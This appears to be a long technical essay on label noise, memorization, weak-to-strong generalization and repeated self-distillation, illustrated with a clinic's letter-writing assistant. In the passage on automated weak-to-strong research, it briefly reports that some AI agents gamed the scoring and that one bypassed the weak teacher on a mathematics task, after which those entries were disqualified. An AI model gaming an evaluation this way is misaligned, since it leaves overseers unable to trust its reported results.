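Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested the harm directly. Their training set had 7,000 photographs from the CIFAR10 collection: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Nothing in a picture of a car predicts its label, so a network can learn the cars' labels only by memorizing each one. At each stage of training, they measured the network's error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and the share of training cars whose labels it still got wrong.

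They compared convolutional networks of different depths, with roughly 1, 10 or 100 adjustable parameters per training image. As the usual picture predicts, shallow networks, and one whose internal features stayed at their random starting values, eventually got worse at telling new cats from new dogs as they memorized more of the cars. The larger, deeper networks showed almost no such decline. They reached their best accuracy on new animals after fitting every random label and stayed close to it until training ended at 1,500 passes through the data.

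Cars look nothing like cats, so a network might store them in a way that doesn't affect how it classifies new animals. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs. The larger deep networks again did best after storing every random label, although with squared loss some architectures got visibly worse afterwards. The main result also held with a different loss, with randomly cropped and flipped images, and with up to 80 percent random labels. More random labels lowered the accuracy the networks reached, partly because they left fewer correct examples to learn from.

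Arpit and colleagues guessed at something similar in 2017. When they replaced some training images of digits with noise, larger networks did better, and they suggested that spare capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from real data. But they saw no such benefit when they gave photographs random labels. The new evidence is stronger, though all of it comes from image classification with small training sets. Language models trained on human preferences might behave differently.

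### How one kernel can hold a rule and its exceptions

The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues shows how this is possible. In the model, a share 1 − ε of the labels follows a rule, and coin tosses decide the rest, which are the facts. The rule is linear, meaning that it takes the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the input's features. A learner that can only represent linear functions gets many of the facts wrong if it recovers the rule, and adjusting its weights to fit the facts makes it follow the rule less accurately.

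A nonlinear kernel has a way out. Write ρ for the overlap between two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical. The kernels in this theory are sums of powers of ρ:

K(ρ) = constant + μ₁² · ρ + terms in ρ², ρ³ and so on

Two different random inputs with a thousand features typically have an overlap ρ of only about 0.03, and its square is about 0.001, so the higher powers of ρ contribute very little between different inputs. When an input is compared with itself, ρ = 1 and all the higher powers contribute in full. The sum of these contributions is called μ⋆².

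The linear part of the kernel applies what the learner is taught about one input to other inputs, which is how it learns the rule. The higher-order part makes each training input more similar to itself and to almost nothing else. The learner can then change its answer to that input without changing its answers to others, which it must do to store a fact.

Training to the end on squared loss fits every label exactly, and the two parts of the kernel divide the work. Let s be the strength of a direction in the training data, which grows with the number of examples, and let b = μ⋆²/μ₁². In that direction the linear part takes a share

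s / (s + b)

of what the labels contain, and the higher-order part takes the remaining b/(s + b). Only the linear part affects new cases. The expression has the same form as the retained share under ridge regression with a penalty of b, so the capacity for storing facts works as a built-in penalty on the rule.

Some penalty is useful, because the random labels make the feedback noisy. Farné and colleagues found the best value for squared loss:

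best b = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This is the variance in the labels that a linear function of the inputs cannot explain, divided by the variance that it can. It equals 0.94 if a tenth of the labels are random, 1.45 if a fifth are, and 5.28 if half are.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová followed the same model through training and found three regimes. If b is below the best value, the error on new cases falls and then rises as the learner fits the random labels, so stopping early helps because it supplies some of the missing penalty. If b is above the best value, the error falls throughout training but never reaches the lowest possible level, because the learner has put too much of the rule into storage. If b is at the best value, the learner fits every random label and still makes fewer errors on new cases than it would with any other kernel in the family, no matter when training with the other kernel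 stops.

The boundary between stopping and continuing depends only on the share of random labels, though the amount of data affects how much harm stopping late does. One common kernel, from a very wide two-layer network with a random first layer and ReLU activation, has a b of about 0.36. This is below the best value for any share of random labels, so stopping early always helps with this kernel. An explicit ridge penalty would work slightly better, but with either method the learner would no longer fit every label exactly.

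The theory covers fixed kernels and doesn't explain how a deep network arrives at a suitable representation, but Farné and colleagues found evidence that some networks learn one. They trained convolutional networks on a similar mixture of cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With features learned by a four-layer network, the refitted layer that did best on new animals also reproduced the random label of every car. With random features, the layer that did best on new animals failed to reproduce many of the car labels.

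### What the same capacity stores

This weakens one reason for the clinic to stop training early. If its assistant is a large, deep network, longer training might recover fine corrections with little harm to the broad preferences. A developer who stops at the first sign that the network is fitting noise could lose those corrections without any benefit.

But the networks that kept the rule intact also stored every arbitrary label on a car. If the clinic's raters click the wrong button on fifty letters, a reward model with enough capacity can store all fifty mistakes, and its accuracy on other letters may not reveal them. The mistakes would matter when the same letters, or very similar ones, came up again.

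Large networks don't always follow the rule either. Liu and Lu trained networks on modular addition with 80 percent of the labels wrong. The networks answered new sums poorly because fitting the wrong labels had distorted their output. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100 percent. The networks had learned the rule, but a user who saw only their original answers would not have benefited from it.

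A harder problem for the clinic is that the assistant could fit a correction without learning it. It could fit the ratings of twenty letters sent to shared accounts by storing twenty separate scores, and still put the twenty-first patient's diagnosis in the subject line. On the training ratings, it would look just like an assistant that had learned the pattern. To tell the two apart, the clinic would have to test the assistant on shared accounts that were absent from training.

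So longer training restores exceptions more reliably than it restores corrections. The model only has to store an exception, but to learn a correction it must also represent the cases the correction covers as similar to one another.

### Why some storing is needed

Single labels can still be worth storing, because a case that looks like an exception may be the first example of a group. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats data as a mixture of many small groups, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. In a long-tailed mixture, a few groups are common and many are rare, so many groups appear only once in the training set.

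Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model gives it only because that example was in the training set:

memorization of example i = P(model gives label i after training with i) − P(model gives label i after training without i)

This would be close to 1 for the surname request in a model that had stored it, since nothing else in the data suggests the name, and close to 0 for a high rating of a clear, polite letter.

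Storing the label of a lone example is likely to improve the answers for its whole group if that group makes up about one case in n, but it gains almost nothing if the group is so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. The learner cannot distinguish these situations from a single example, so it has to store the label in both or lose accuracy on the groups that make up about one case in n. Together, those groups are a substantial share of all cases in a long-tailed mixture.

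Feldman works through an example with 50,000 groups whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17 percent are the only example from their group. A learner that fails to fit these has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15 percent when there are ten equally common labels.

The same argument applies to some wrong labels. If a rater clicks the wrong button on an ordinary letter, the labels on hundreds of similar letters outweigh the mistake, and storing it is useless or harmful. But when a letter is the only one of its kind, the learner has no better evidence than that letter's label. The learner does best to store the label as long as it is more likely to be right than any alternative, so an occasional mistake becomes the model's answer for every letter of that kind.

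Feldman's argument requires that learning one member of a group improves the answers for the others. This can't happen in the Rules-and-Facts model, because its facts are unrelated and storing one doesn't help with any other input. Real feedback probably contains both kinds of case. Storing the first letter to a patient with a shared account helps with the second such letter only if the assistant treats the two as similar. Otherwise, the first letter is as unrelated to other inputs as a randomly labelled car. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, go further than Feldman and argue that stored rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features.

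*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on images and language support Feldman's theory. It also cautions that the theoretical settings may not carry over to more typical datasets, and that memorizing errors can hurt if there are many of them. If the theory holds, limits on memorization reduce accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones. These limits include strong penalties, model compression, and privacy protections that prevent a model from storing single examples. In the clinic, accuracy would fall most for patients with unusual circumstances.

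### Early errors in language models

The linguist Charles Yang has proposed that learners generalize a rule across N items only if it has at most N/ln N exceptions, which is about 145 when N is 1,000, and that they fail completely above that limit. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) tested this idea in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, using small models trained from scratch. Each training sentence consisted of three nonsense words followed by the same words in a new order. Most sentences used one new order, and the exceptions used another.

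The models often learned the main order even with more exceptions than the limit allows. For words absent from training, they preferred it to an order that was also absent. In six tests, Friedman and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy at the predicted limit. Repetition also made up for a shortage of examples. Models that saw each sentence four times learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, while models that saw each one ten times began to learn from 2,000. This is one reason for longer training when a narrow correction has few examples.

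Longer training helps less if the model first learns the wrong rule. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a language model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words and tested it at intervals on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Each kind had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model should assign the grammatical one a higher probability. For 34 kinds, the model's average preference was right both early and late in training, and none went from right to wrong. For nine, it was wrong early and right late. For the other 24, it was wrong both early and late, although one of these had become right by the last few checks.

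One persistent failure involves pairs such as "Patrick is irritating to talk to", which is grammatical, and "Patrick is about to talk to", which is not. After "is", the word "about" is 649 times as common as "irritating" in a large collection of American English. Manna and colleagues suggest that a language model early in training predicts each word mainly from the one before it, so common word pairs can make it prefer the wrong sentence. Later evidence against that preference is weak and comes slowly. They judged 14 of the 24 failures to be fair tests of this idea and found that 12 of those fitted it. They made these judgements by hand, before comparing the model with a table of word-pair frequencies.

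"Stuck" may be too strong a word. The model was small and trained only briefly, and GPT-2, an older model trained for longer on far more text, scored higher on the same tests. The nine late recoveries are what the retained-share formula predicts for components with small eigenvalues. Some of the 24 failures might also have recovered with more training, but the experiment ended too soon to tell.

These errors arose without bad labels. The model learned real word-pair frequencies before it learned the grammar that should have overridden them. Its training text also contained sentences that counted against the wrong preference, but the clinic's raters consistently prefer longer letters, so further training on their choices would only fit the model more closely to that preference.

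## What a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor

The clinic's raters know things about their patients that the assistant does not. In other settings, the student model is more capable than the teacher that labels its data, so the teacher's errors include everything the teacher doesn't understand. Researchers have found that the same model can both copy these errors and become more accurate than its teacher, even though it has no other labels to learn from.

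### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether people could supervise models much more capable than themselves. Such models did not exist yet, so the team, at OpenAI, let a small language model stand in for the person. For each task they fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels, and this became the teacher. The teacher then labelled a fresh set of examples, and a larger pretrained model, the student, trained on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could possibly do. They called that accuracy the ceiling, and scored the student by the performance gap recovered:

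gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student trained on its labels 65 percent, and the same model trained on correct labels 80 percent, the student has recovered 5 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 0.25. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

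The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. When students predicted which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred, using the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

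That last task is most like the clinic's, and Burns and colleagues left open why the result was poor. Even a high score would not show that the student had learned fine corrections, because the score averages over all test cases. Suppose the subject-line rule decides one comparison in a hundred, and a student always gets those comparisons wrong but matches the 80 percent ceiling everywhere else. Its accuracy is 79 percent, and it has recovered 0.95 of the gap without learning the rule.

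### Copying the teacher's mistakes

With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly copies its teacher and recovers none of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues saw students move partway toward copying. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on real human preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. It could not have memorized labels it had not yet seen, so it must have been learning patterns in the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the fraction of the gap recovered by about 0.05 on preferences and 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

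Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the mistakes of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited.

Adding a loss term that favours confident predictions, including those that contradict the teacher, can strengthen this effect. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. When the student was small, training with the term did slightly worse than ordinary training.

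Human teachers may be harder to improve on. A language model learns from so much human writing that it may represent human mistakes far better than a small model's. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason their results could be too optimistic. The clinic's raters make this kind of mistake when they prefer longer letters.

### A much higher score in 2026

The best result on language models so far came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a chat preference task with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Several of the agents' methods used the student's representation to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust.

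The student's training data contained no correct labels, but the agents relied on correct labels to search for a method. They could make unlimited submissions to a server that scored their predictions against the correct answers, which a developer with only a weak teacher could not do. Some agents also gamed the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on a mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and bypassed the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries. The 0.97 result therefore shows that a method can reach nearly full performance using weak labels on this task, but not that anyone could have found that method from weak labels alone.

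### A student that filters its teacher

A student doesn't need pretraining to beat its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Training adjusts only how the second layer combines the random features that the first layer produces. The student has many more of these features than the teacher. The teacher trains on unlimited correct labels until it reaches the lowest error its features allow. The student's second layer starts at zero and trains only on the teacher's outputs.

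A very wide student of this kind has a fixed kernel, so it retains a share 1 − e^(−λ_k t) of each component k in the teacher's outputs. The student can therefore only shrink these components. It becomes more accurate than the teacher if most of what it shrinks is error.

In the simplest case the target is a single component of size 1, and the squared error of a model that always outputs zero is also 1. The teacher's few random features mix this component with many others. Its best fit captures part of the target and brings in unwanted components that belong to the same features. If the teacher's squared error is L, the geometry of least squares fixes both amounts:

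amount of the target in the teacher = 1 − L

squared size of the unwanted components = L(1 − L)

The missing part of the target contributes L² to the teacher's error, and the unwanted components contribute the rest. With L = 0.1, the teacher has nine tenths of the target. The missing tenth contributes 0.01 to its error, and the unwanted components contribute 0.09.

If the target has a large eigenvalue and the unwanted components have small ones, the student fits the target first. Stopping then leaves it with an error of about L², or 0.01, a tenth of the teacher's error. If it keeps training, it gradually fits the unwanted components too, and its error rises to the teacher's 0.1.

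Medvedev and colleagues prove that a similar gain occurs, with high probability, in two kinds of network. In a linear network whose inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others, the student's error is at most roughly the square of the teacher's. In a ReLU network with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, it is at most roughly the teacher's error raised to the power 1.49. The second result also relies on a standard assumption that the eigenfunctions behave like normally distributed variables. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a teacher error of 0.01 would give a student error of at most 0.0001 in the linear network and about 0.001 in the ReLU network. The real gain may be larger than the proven minimum, since the student's error in simulations of the ReLU network scaled as the teacher's error raised to the power 1.85.

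### Why the square is the limit

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that such a student cannot do much better than the square:

student's error ≥ ¼ · (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾ · L²

This requires only that scaling down all the finished model's outputs by the same factor would not make them fit its training labels any better. Gradient descent from zero meets this condition no matter when it stops, and so does training with a penalty that pulls the model towards zero.

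Geometrically, the property confines the student to a ball whose diameter runs from the function that always outputs zero to the teacher. The teacher lies in a similar ball whose diameter runs from zero to the target. When the teacher is far from the target, no point in the student's ball is close to the target either.

| Teacher's error | Student's error if it removes every unwanted component | Lowest error the limit allows |
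|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A teacher barely better than a constant guess cannot train an accurate student in this way. The limit applies to any features, even excellent ones from pretraining, as long as the student learns from zero how to combine them. Long chains of students that teach one another have a similar limit of ¼ · L².

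### What the filter does to a correct correction

These gains depend on Medvedev and colleagues' assumption that the target lies entirely in the leading components, the ones with the largest eigenvalues. Anything else in the teacher's outputs is then error, and the student loses nothing by discarding it. The assumption fails if the target includes a fine correction outside those components.

Suppose the clinic's target has a broad part of size 1 with an eigenvalue of 1, and a correction of size 0.2 with an eigenvalue of 0.01. The teacher has learned nine tenths of the broad part and the whole of the correction. It also makes errors with a total squared size of 0.09 in other components with eigenvalues of 0.01. If the student stops at t = 10, the squared errors are:

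| Source of error | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Missing share of the broad part | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Missing share of the correction | 0 | 0.033 |
| Unwanted components | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.100 | 0.044 |

The student has less than half its teacher's error, but it has lost nine tenths of a correction that the teacher had right. A filter that removes the teacher's fine errors also removes its fine corrections if the two have similar eigenvalues.

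The theorems therefore explain how a student with a flawed teacher can recover the broad part of what people want. They give no reason to expect that it will also recover the fine corrections, and the same mechanism can make the student worse than its teacher on those.

### Which errors the student inherits

As Sudjianto and Burakov found, a student with a fixed representation inherits only the systematic errors that it can represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact rule for a student that learns everything its representation can express and nothing outside it:

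student's error = its error with correct labels + the part of the teacher's error that it can represent

Both errors are squared and averaged over cases.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, a student has an error of 2 even with correct labels. Each of two possible worlds has one supervisor with an error of 8 and another with an error of 2. The worlds differ only in which supervisor makes the kind of mistake the student can represent.

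| World | Supervisor's error | Can the student represent it? | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | No | 2 |
| A | 2 | Yes | 4 |
| B | 8 | Yes | 10 |
| B | 2 | No | 2 |

The supervisors' average error is 5 in both worlds, but the students' average error is 3 in world A and 6 in world B. In world A, the supervisor with four times the error produces the better student. A clinic that always hired the most accurate raters, or chose the most accurate model as a teacher, could therefore end up with a worse student.

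A large network can represent almost any mistake on its training examples, so the division has to be less strict for such a student. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) distinguishes a model's principal representation from the rest of its internal features. The principal part consists of directions that are much the same in a sample as in the whole population, so what the model learns through them carries over to new cases. The other directions are close to random from one example to the next. They let the model memorize labels, as the higher-order part of the kernel does in the Rules-and-Facts model, but they hardly affect its answers to new cases.

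Xue and colleagues prove that weak labels cost the student the part of the target that its own principal representation can express and the teacher's cannot. In their illustration, the correct label is a random number y. The student has a feature equal to y, and the teacher has only a noisy version of it. The best the teacher can do is to output

0.6 · y + 0.49 · noise

The teacher's squared error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from the missing 0.4 of y and 0.24 from the noise. The student fits the teacher's outputs almost perfectly on its training examples, including the noise. It stores the noise in features that don't carry over to new cases, so its error there is 0.16. The student still learns 0.6y instead of y, because its feature can easily express a uniformly shrunken y. This student improves on its teacher without stopping early, and its error is again the square of its teacher's.

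To test the idea on real models, Xue and colleagues measured, without using labels, how much of the student's principal representation the teacher's did not cover. They compared 150 small networks as teachers of a model that predicts molecular properties, 22 text-embedding models as teachers of a stronger one, and 28 language models as teachers of another, Qwen-7B. In all three cases the measure correlated strongly with the student's error. The Qwen-7B experiment is the most informative because fine-tuning changed the entire network, whereas the theory assumes a fixed representation.

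### What correct labels add

The measure predicts how students will compare across teachers, but it doesn't prove that a particular student is better than its teacher. Li and Cai show that unlabelled data cannot always settle this, however much of it there is. The improvement from teacher to student is

average of teacher² − average of student² − 2 × average of [target × (teacher − student)]

The first two averages need only the outputs of the two models. The last one also needs the target.

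In their example, each input has three independent features, u, z and v, which are +1 or −1 with equal chance. A supervisor outputs 2u + z + v. The student cannot represent v, so it learns 2u + z. If the target is u/2 + v, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse than its supervisor. If the target is the opposite, −u/2 − v, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the student is better. The outputs of the student, the supervisor and a second supervisor in the example are the same for both targets, so they can't show which target is correct. Without correct labels, any procedure for deciding whether the student is an improvement will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two targets.

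A modest number of correct labels can decide the question, because they only have to estimate one average. The number needed is proportional to

variance of the noise / (size of the improvement)²

so it takes four times as many labels to detect an improvement half as large. Correct labels can also show how much weight to give each of several supervisors. With m supervisors and n correct labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most

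v · (m − 1) / n

where v is an upper limit on the average squared size of the labels, noise included. If v is 1 and there are five supervisors, a hundred correct labels keep this loss to 0.04 or less. The size of the student's representation doesn't enter the formula. By contrast, a student that learns from correct labels alone needs more of them as the target becomes more complex. Li and Cai find that weak supervisors are worth using when correct labels are scarce and some mixture of the supervisors already captures most of the target.

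Burns and colleagues found a related benefit in language models. Training a strong model on weak labels made the right answers easier to read from its activations, even though its outputs still reproduced some of the teacher's mistakes. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations using correct labels, and it averaged 72 percent accuracy with the original pretrained model and 78 percent with a model that had first trained on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82 percent.

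Correct labels help less with narrow rules if the developers choose which comparisons to label at random. If a kind of case occurs with frequency p, the probability that n random comparisons include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. About one comparison in a hundred can show the effect of the clinic's subject-line rule, so a hundred random comparisons have a 37 percent chance of including none. For a rule that matters in one comparison in a thousand, the chance is 90 percent. The clinic could seek out letters to shared accounts and label those, but only if someone there already suspects that the teacher gets them wrong.

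Li and Cai's results apply to squared loss and to learners whose outputs depend linearly on their labels, and all their experiments use synthetic data. It is still unknown how often the accuracy of real supervisors misleads developers in this way.

### Too few labels, narrow networks and penalties

Early stopping and a limited representation are two of several filters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) removes both, along with any advantage in size. The teacher and student perform the same kind of unpenalized linear regression and train to full convergence. The student can still beat its teacher if it receives the right number of teacher-labelled examples.

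With fewer examples than parameters, the student can reproduce only part of the teacher. It misses much of the target if it has too few examples and learns the teacher's noise if it has too many. The number of examples acts as the budget that Simon and colleagues described, which is divided among the components of the target. When the budget is small, most of it goes to components with large eigenvalues. The useful range of example counts depends on the amount of noise and on how quickly the data's variance falls from one direction to the next. For some values of these two quantities, there are two useful ranges with a harmful one between them.

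Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more random features than the teacher. How much of the teacher's error the student filters out depends on whichever it has less of, examples or features, and adding more of the other only makes its estimates steadier. As evidence of the same limit in language models, Zeinalpour and Najafi cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its teacher.

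According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Moniri and Hassani (2025) showed that a suitable penalty can also help, by letting a student compensate for a teacher whose own penalty was too weak. Wu and colleagues (2026) found that with the right combination of penalty, width and sample size, a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as the models and datasets grow.

For the clinic, these methods have the same drawback as early stopping, and none of them can supply a correction the teacher has never made.

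### Detail that the labels lack

A correction missing from the labels has to come from the student's pretraining. If the student already makes the correction before fine-tuning, the weak labels can only weaken it. Suppose the student starts with the whole correction, of size 0.2, and the teacher's labels contain none of it. With an eigenvalue of 0.01, the formula for fine-tuning leaves the student with 0.18 at t = 10 but only 0.04 at t = 160. The slow learning that kept the correction out of the student in the earlier example now helps preserve it. Medvedev and colleagues' limit does not apply because the student doesn't start from zero. If the pretrained model is already better than the teacher, the student can outperform the teacher by any margin.

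That gives developers a reason to keep the student close to its pretrained state. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a strong reward model on weak labels and add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model's representation. Across several datasets and model families, the penalty improved the reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of preference data and left it competitive on familiar ones.

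Pretraining can also give the student a feature that combines what the teacher gets right with the correction it lacks. Suppose the target is the sum of a broad part and an independent correction, which make up 99 percent and 1 percent of its squared size, and the teacher outputs only the broad part. If the student has a single feature that combines the two in the same proportions as the target, the best fit to the teacher's labels is 0.99 times that feature. The student then applies 99 percent of a correction that its labels never contained. A student with a separate feature for each part has a richer representation, but it can fit the labels perfectly using the broad feature alone, in which case it doesn't apply the correction at all.

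Both results agree with Xue and colleagues' formula, because only the student with separate features can express the correction alone. In the clinic, the assistant might use a single concept for revealing medical details to someone other than the patient. A teacher that marks letters down for printing a diagnosis on the envelope would then also teach the assistant to keep diagnoses out of the subject lines of emails to a shared account. If the assistant instead represented envelopes and shared accounts separately, it would learn only to keep diagnoses off envelopes.

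*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) mathematically models this kind of recovery, which it calls feature elicitation. The setup has several tasks, each with its own reward. The weak model learns the reward for one task from noisy examples, and its features start out confined to the directions that matter for that task. The strong model's advantage is latent knowledge that the weak labels can bring out. The experiments accompanying the proofs are small simulations, so evidence on real language models has to come from elsewhere.

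Before weak supervision, Burns and colleagues tried to make the relevant features more prominent by training the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the preference data, without labels showing which responses people had preferred. This raised the gap recovered on the preference task by 0.1 to 0.2. Also stopping training at the best moment raised it to between 0.3 and 0.4. However, some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so their text may have contained hints that a real weak supervisor could not provide.

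The methods that Claude's agents discovered also worked best where the student already knew a lot. The most successful one, applied unchanged to both subjects, recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another relied heavily on the predictions the student made before fine-tuning. It recovered 0.75 of the gap on mathematics, but Anthropic reports that it made results worse on coding, where those predictions were much poorer.

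Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' best methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The pretrained model's preferences between responses gave too little signal to correct the weak labels. The researchers suspect they had not found a good way to elicit those preferences, since they had only asked the model to choose between A and B in a single token.

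Models may also succeed on such tests partly because their pretraining data resemble the test. Burns and colleagues note that this is probably true of many of their language tasks. Such exposure is not essential, since they found that an image model pretrained without labels could still surpass a weak teacher by a wide margin. But none of these experiments measured narrow corrections separately from overall accuracy. A language model's pretraining data probably include a good deal about medical privacy and shared email accounts, so it might supply the subject-line rule without help. It is much less likely to supply a rule that only this clinic has, or the preference of the few patients who dislike the word "battle".

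What the strong model learned in pretraining can also be wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases in which the teacher is uncertain and the strong model is confidently mistaken. Of the quantities it compares, variance in the strong model's predictions was most closely associated with these failures, so it might serve as a warning. The clinic would need such a warning for letters on which its raters have no firm view, because their ratings would do little to correct a rule the assistant had learned in pretraining.

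## What is lost when models are trained on model outputs again and again

A student can become the teacher of the next model, and each round of training then filters what the previous round left. In self-distillation, the simplest case, one model trains on the original labels, a new model of the same design trains on the first model's predictions for the same inputs, a third trains on the second's predictions, and so on. Only the first round uses the original labels, so later rounds can't recover from their own labels what an earlier round dropped.

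### One filter after another

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, worked out the result for kernel regression with a penalty. If a component has eigenvalue d and the penalty has strength c, one round retains d/(d + c) of the component, as in ridge regression. The next round retains a share of what is left, so the shares multiply:

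retained share after n rounds = d/(d + c₁) × d/(d + c₂) × … × d/(d + cₙ)

Suppose the penalty stays the same and each round retains 99%, 90% and 50% of three components, respectively. After five rounds, about 95%, 59% and 3% of the original components remain, so fewer and fewer components make up the solution as the rounds continue.

This helps as long as the weak components are mostly noise. In one example from Mobahi and colleagues, the training data were eleven noisy points from a sine wave. Self-distillation at first improved the fitted curve, but further rounds smoothed it so much that it underfitted.

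In the actual analysis the penalty changes from round to round, because the developer fixes a tolerance instead. Each model may miss its labels by an average squared error of ε, and the penalty is whatever value of c gives exactly that error:

average over components of [amount in the labels × c/(c + d)]² = ε

Each round shrinks the labels, but the tolerance ε stays the same. The next model's error can therefore be larger relative to its labels, so c rises. Once the average squared label is no larger than ε, a model that always outputs zero is within the tolerance, and the solution collapses to zero.

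Suppose the three components have eigenvalues of 99, 9 and 1, and the original labels contain one unit of each. With a tolerance of 0.087, c equals 1 in the first round.

| Round | Shares with a fixed penalty | Penalty under a fixed tolerance | Shares with a fixed tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99, 0.90, 0.50 | 1 | 0.99, 0.90, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98, 0.81, 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.95, 0.60, 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.97, 0.73, 0.13 | 29 | 0.73, 0.14, 0.003 |
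| 4 | 0.96, 0.66, 0.06 | 200 | 0.24, 0.006, almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.95, 0.59, 0.03 | none needed | 0, 0, 0 |

The fixed-penalty example therefore understates the loss. A tighter tolerance delays the collapse, and with a tolerance of zero, every model would copy its labels, so nothing would change.

Three rounds with a fixed tolerance separate the components more sharply than stopping early in a single round can. However strong the penalty, one round never makes the ratio between two components' shares larger than the ratio between their eigenvalues, which is 9 for the second and third components. After three rounds, the ratio between their shares is 47.

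Mobahi and colleagues also ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation with ordinary image classifiers. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while accuracy on new images rose and then declined. Networks trained without self-distillation and stopped early at the same training loss did worse on new images than the self-distilled ones. These results are consistent with the proofs, which cover only kernels and squared loss.

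Suppose the clinic trained five models in a row, each starting from zero and stopping at t = 10. The raters' preference for longer letters, with an eigenvalue of 1, would remain almost unchanged. The subject-line correction, with an eigenvalue of 0.01, would shrink to less than a hundred-thousandth of its size.

### Mixing the original labels back in

The loss has a limit if every round also uses the original labels. Let them have a weight of α in each round's training targets, with the previous model's predictions making up the rest. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (2021) shows that with a fixed penalty, endless rounds of this mixed self-distillation end at

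retained share = d / (d + c/α)

A single round with a penalty 1/α times as strong would retain the same amount. If the original labels have a weight of α = 0.1, the three components in the example settle at 0.91, 0.47 and 0.09 instead of all falling to zero.

*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that in ridge regression, if the developer chooses the best mix in each round, further rounds never increase the expected error on new cases. The best weight can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and the round then subtracts some of the teacher's predictions instead of adding them.

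### Rare words and model collapse

When a model generates its successor's training data, some content is also lost by chance, just as a random sample of comparisons can miss a narrow rule. A word that appears on average once in 30,000 words has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a 30,000-word sample. A successor whose vocabulary comes only from that sample can then never produce the word.

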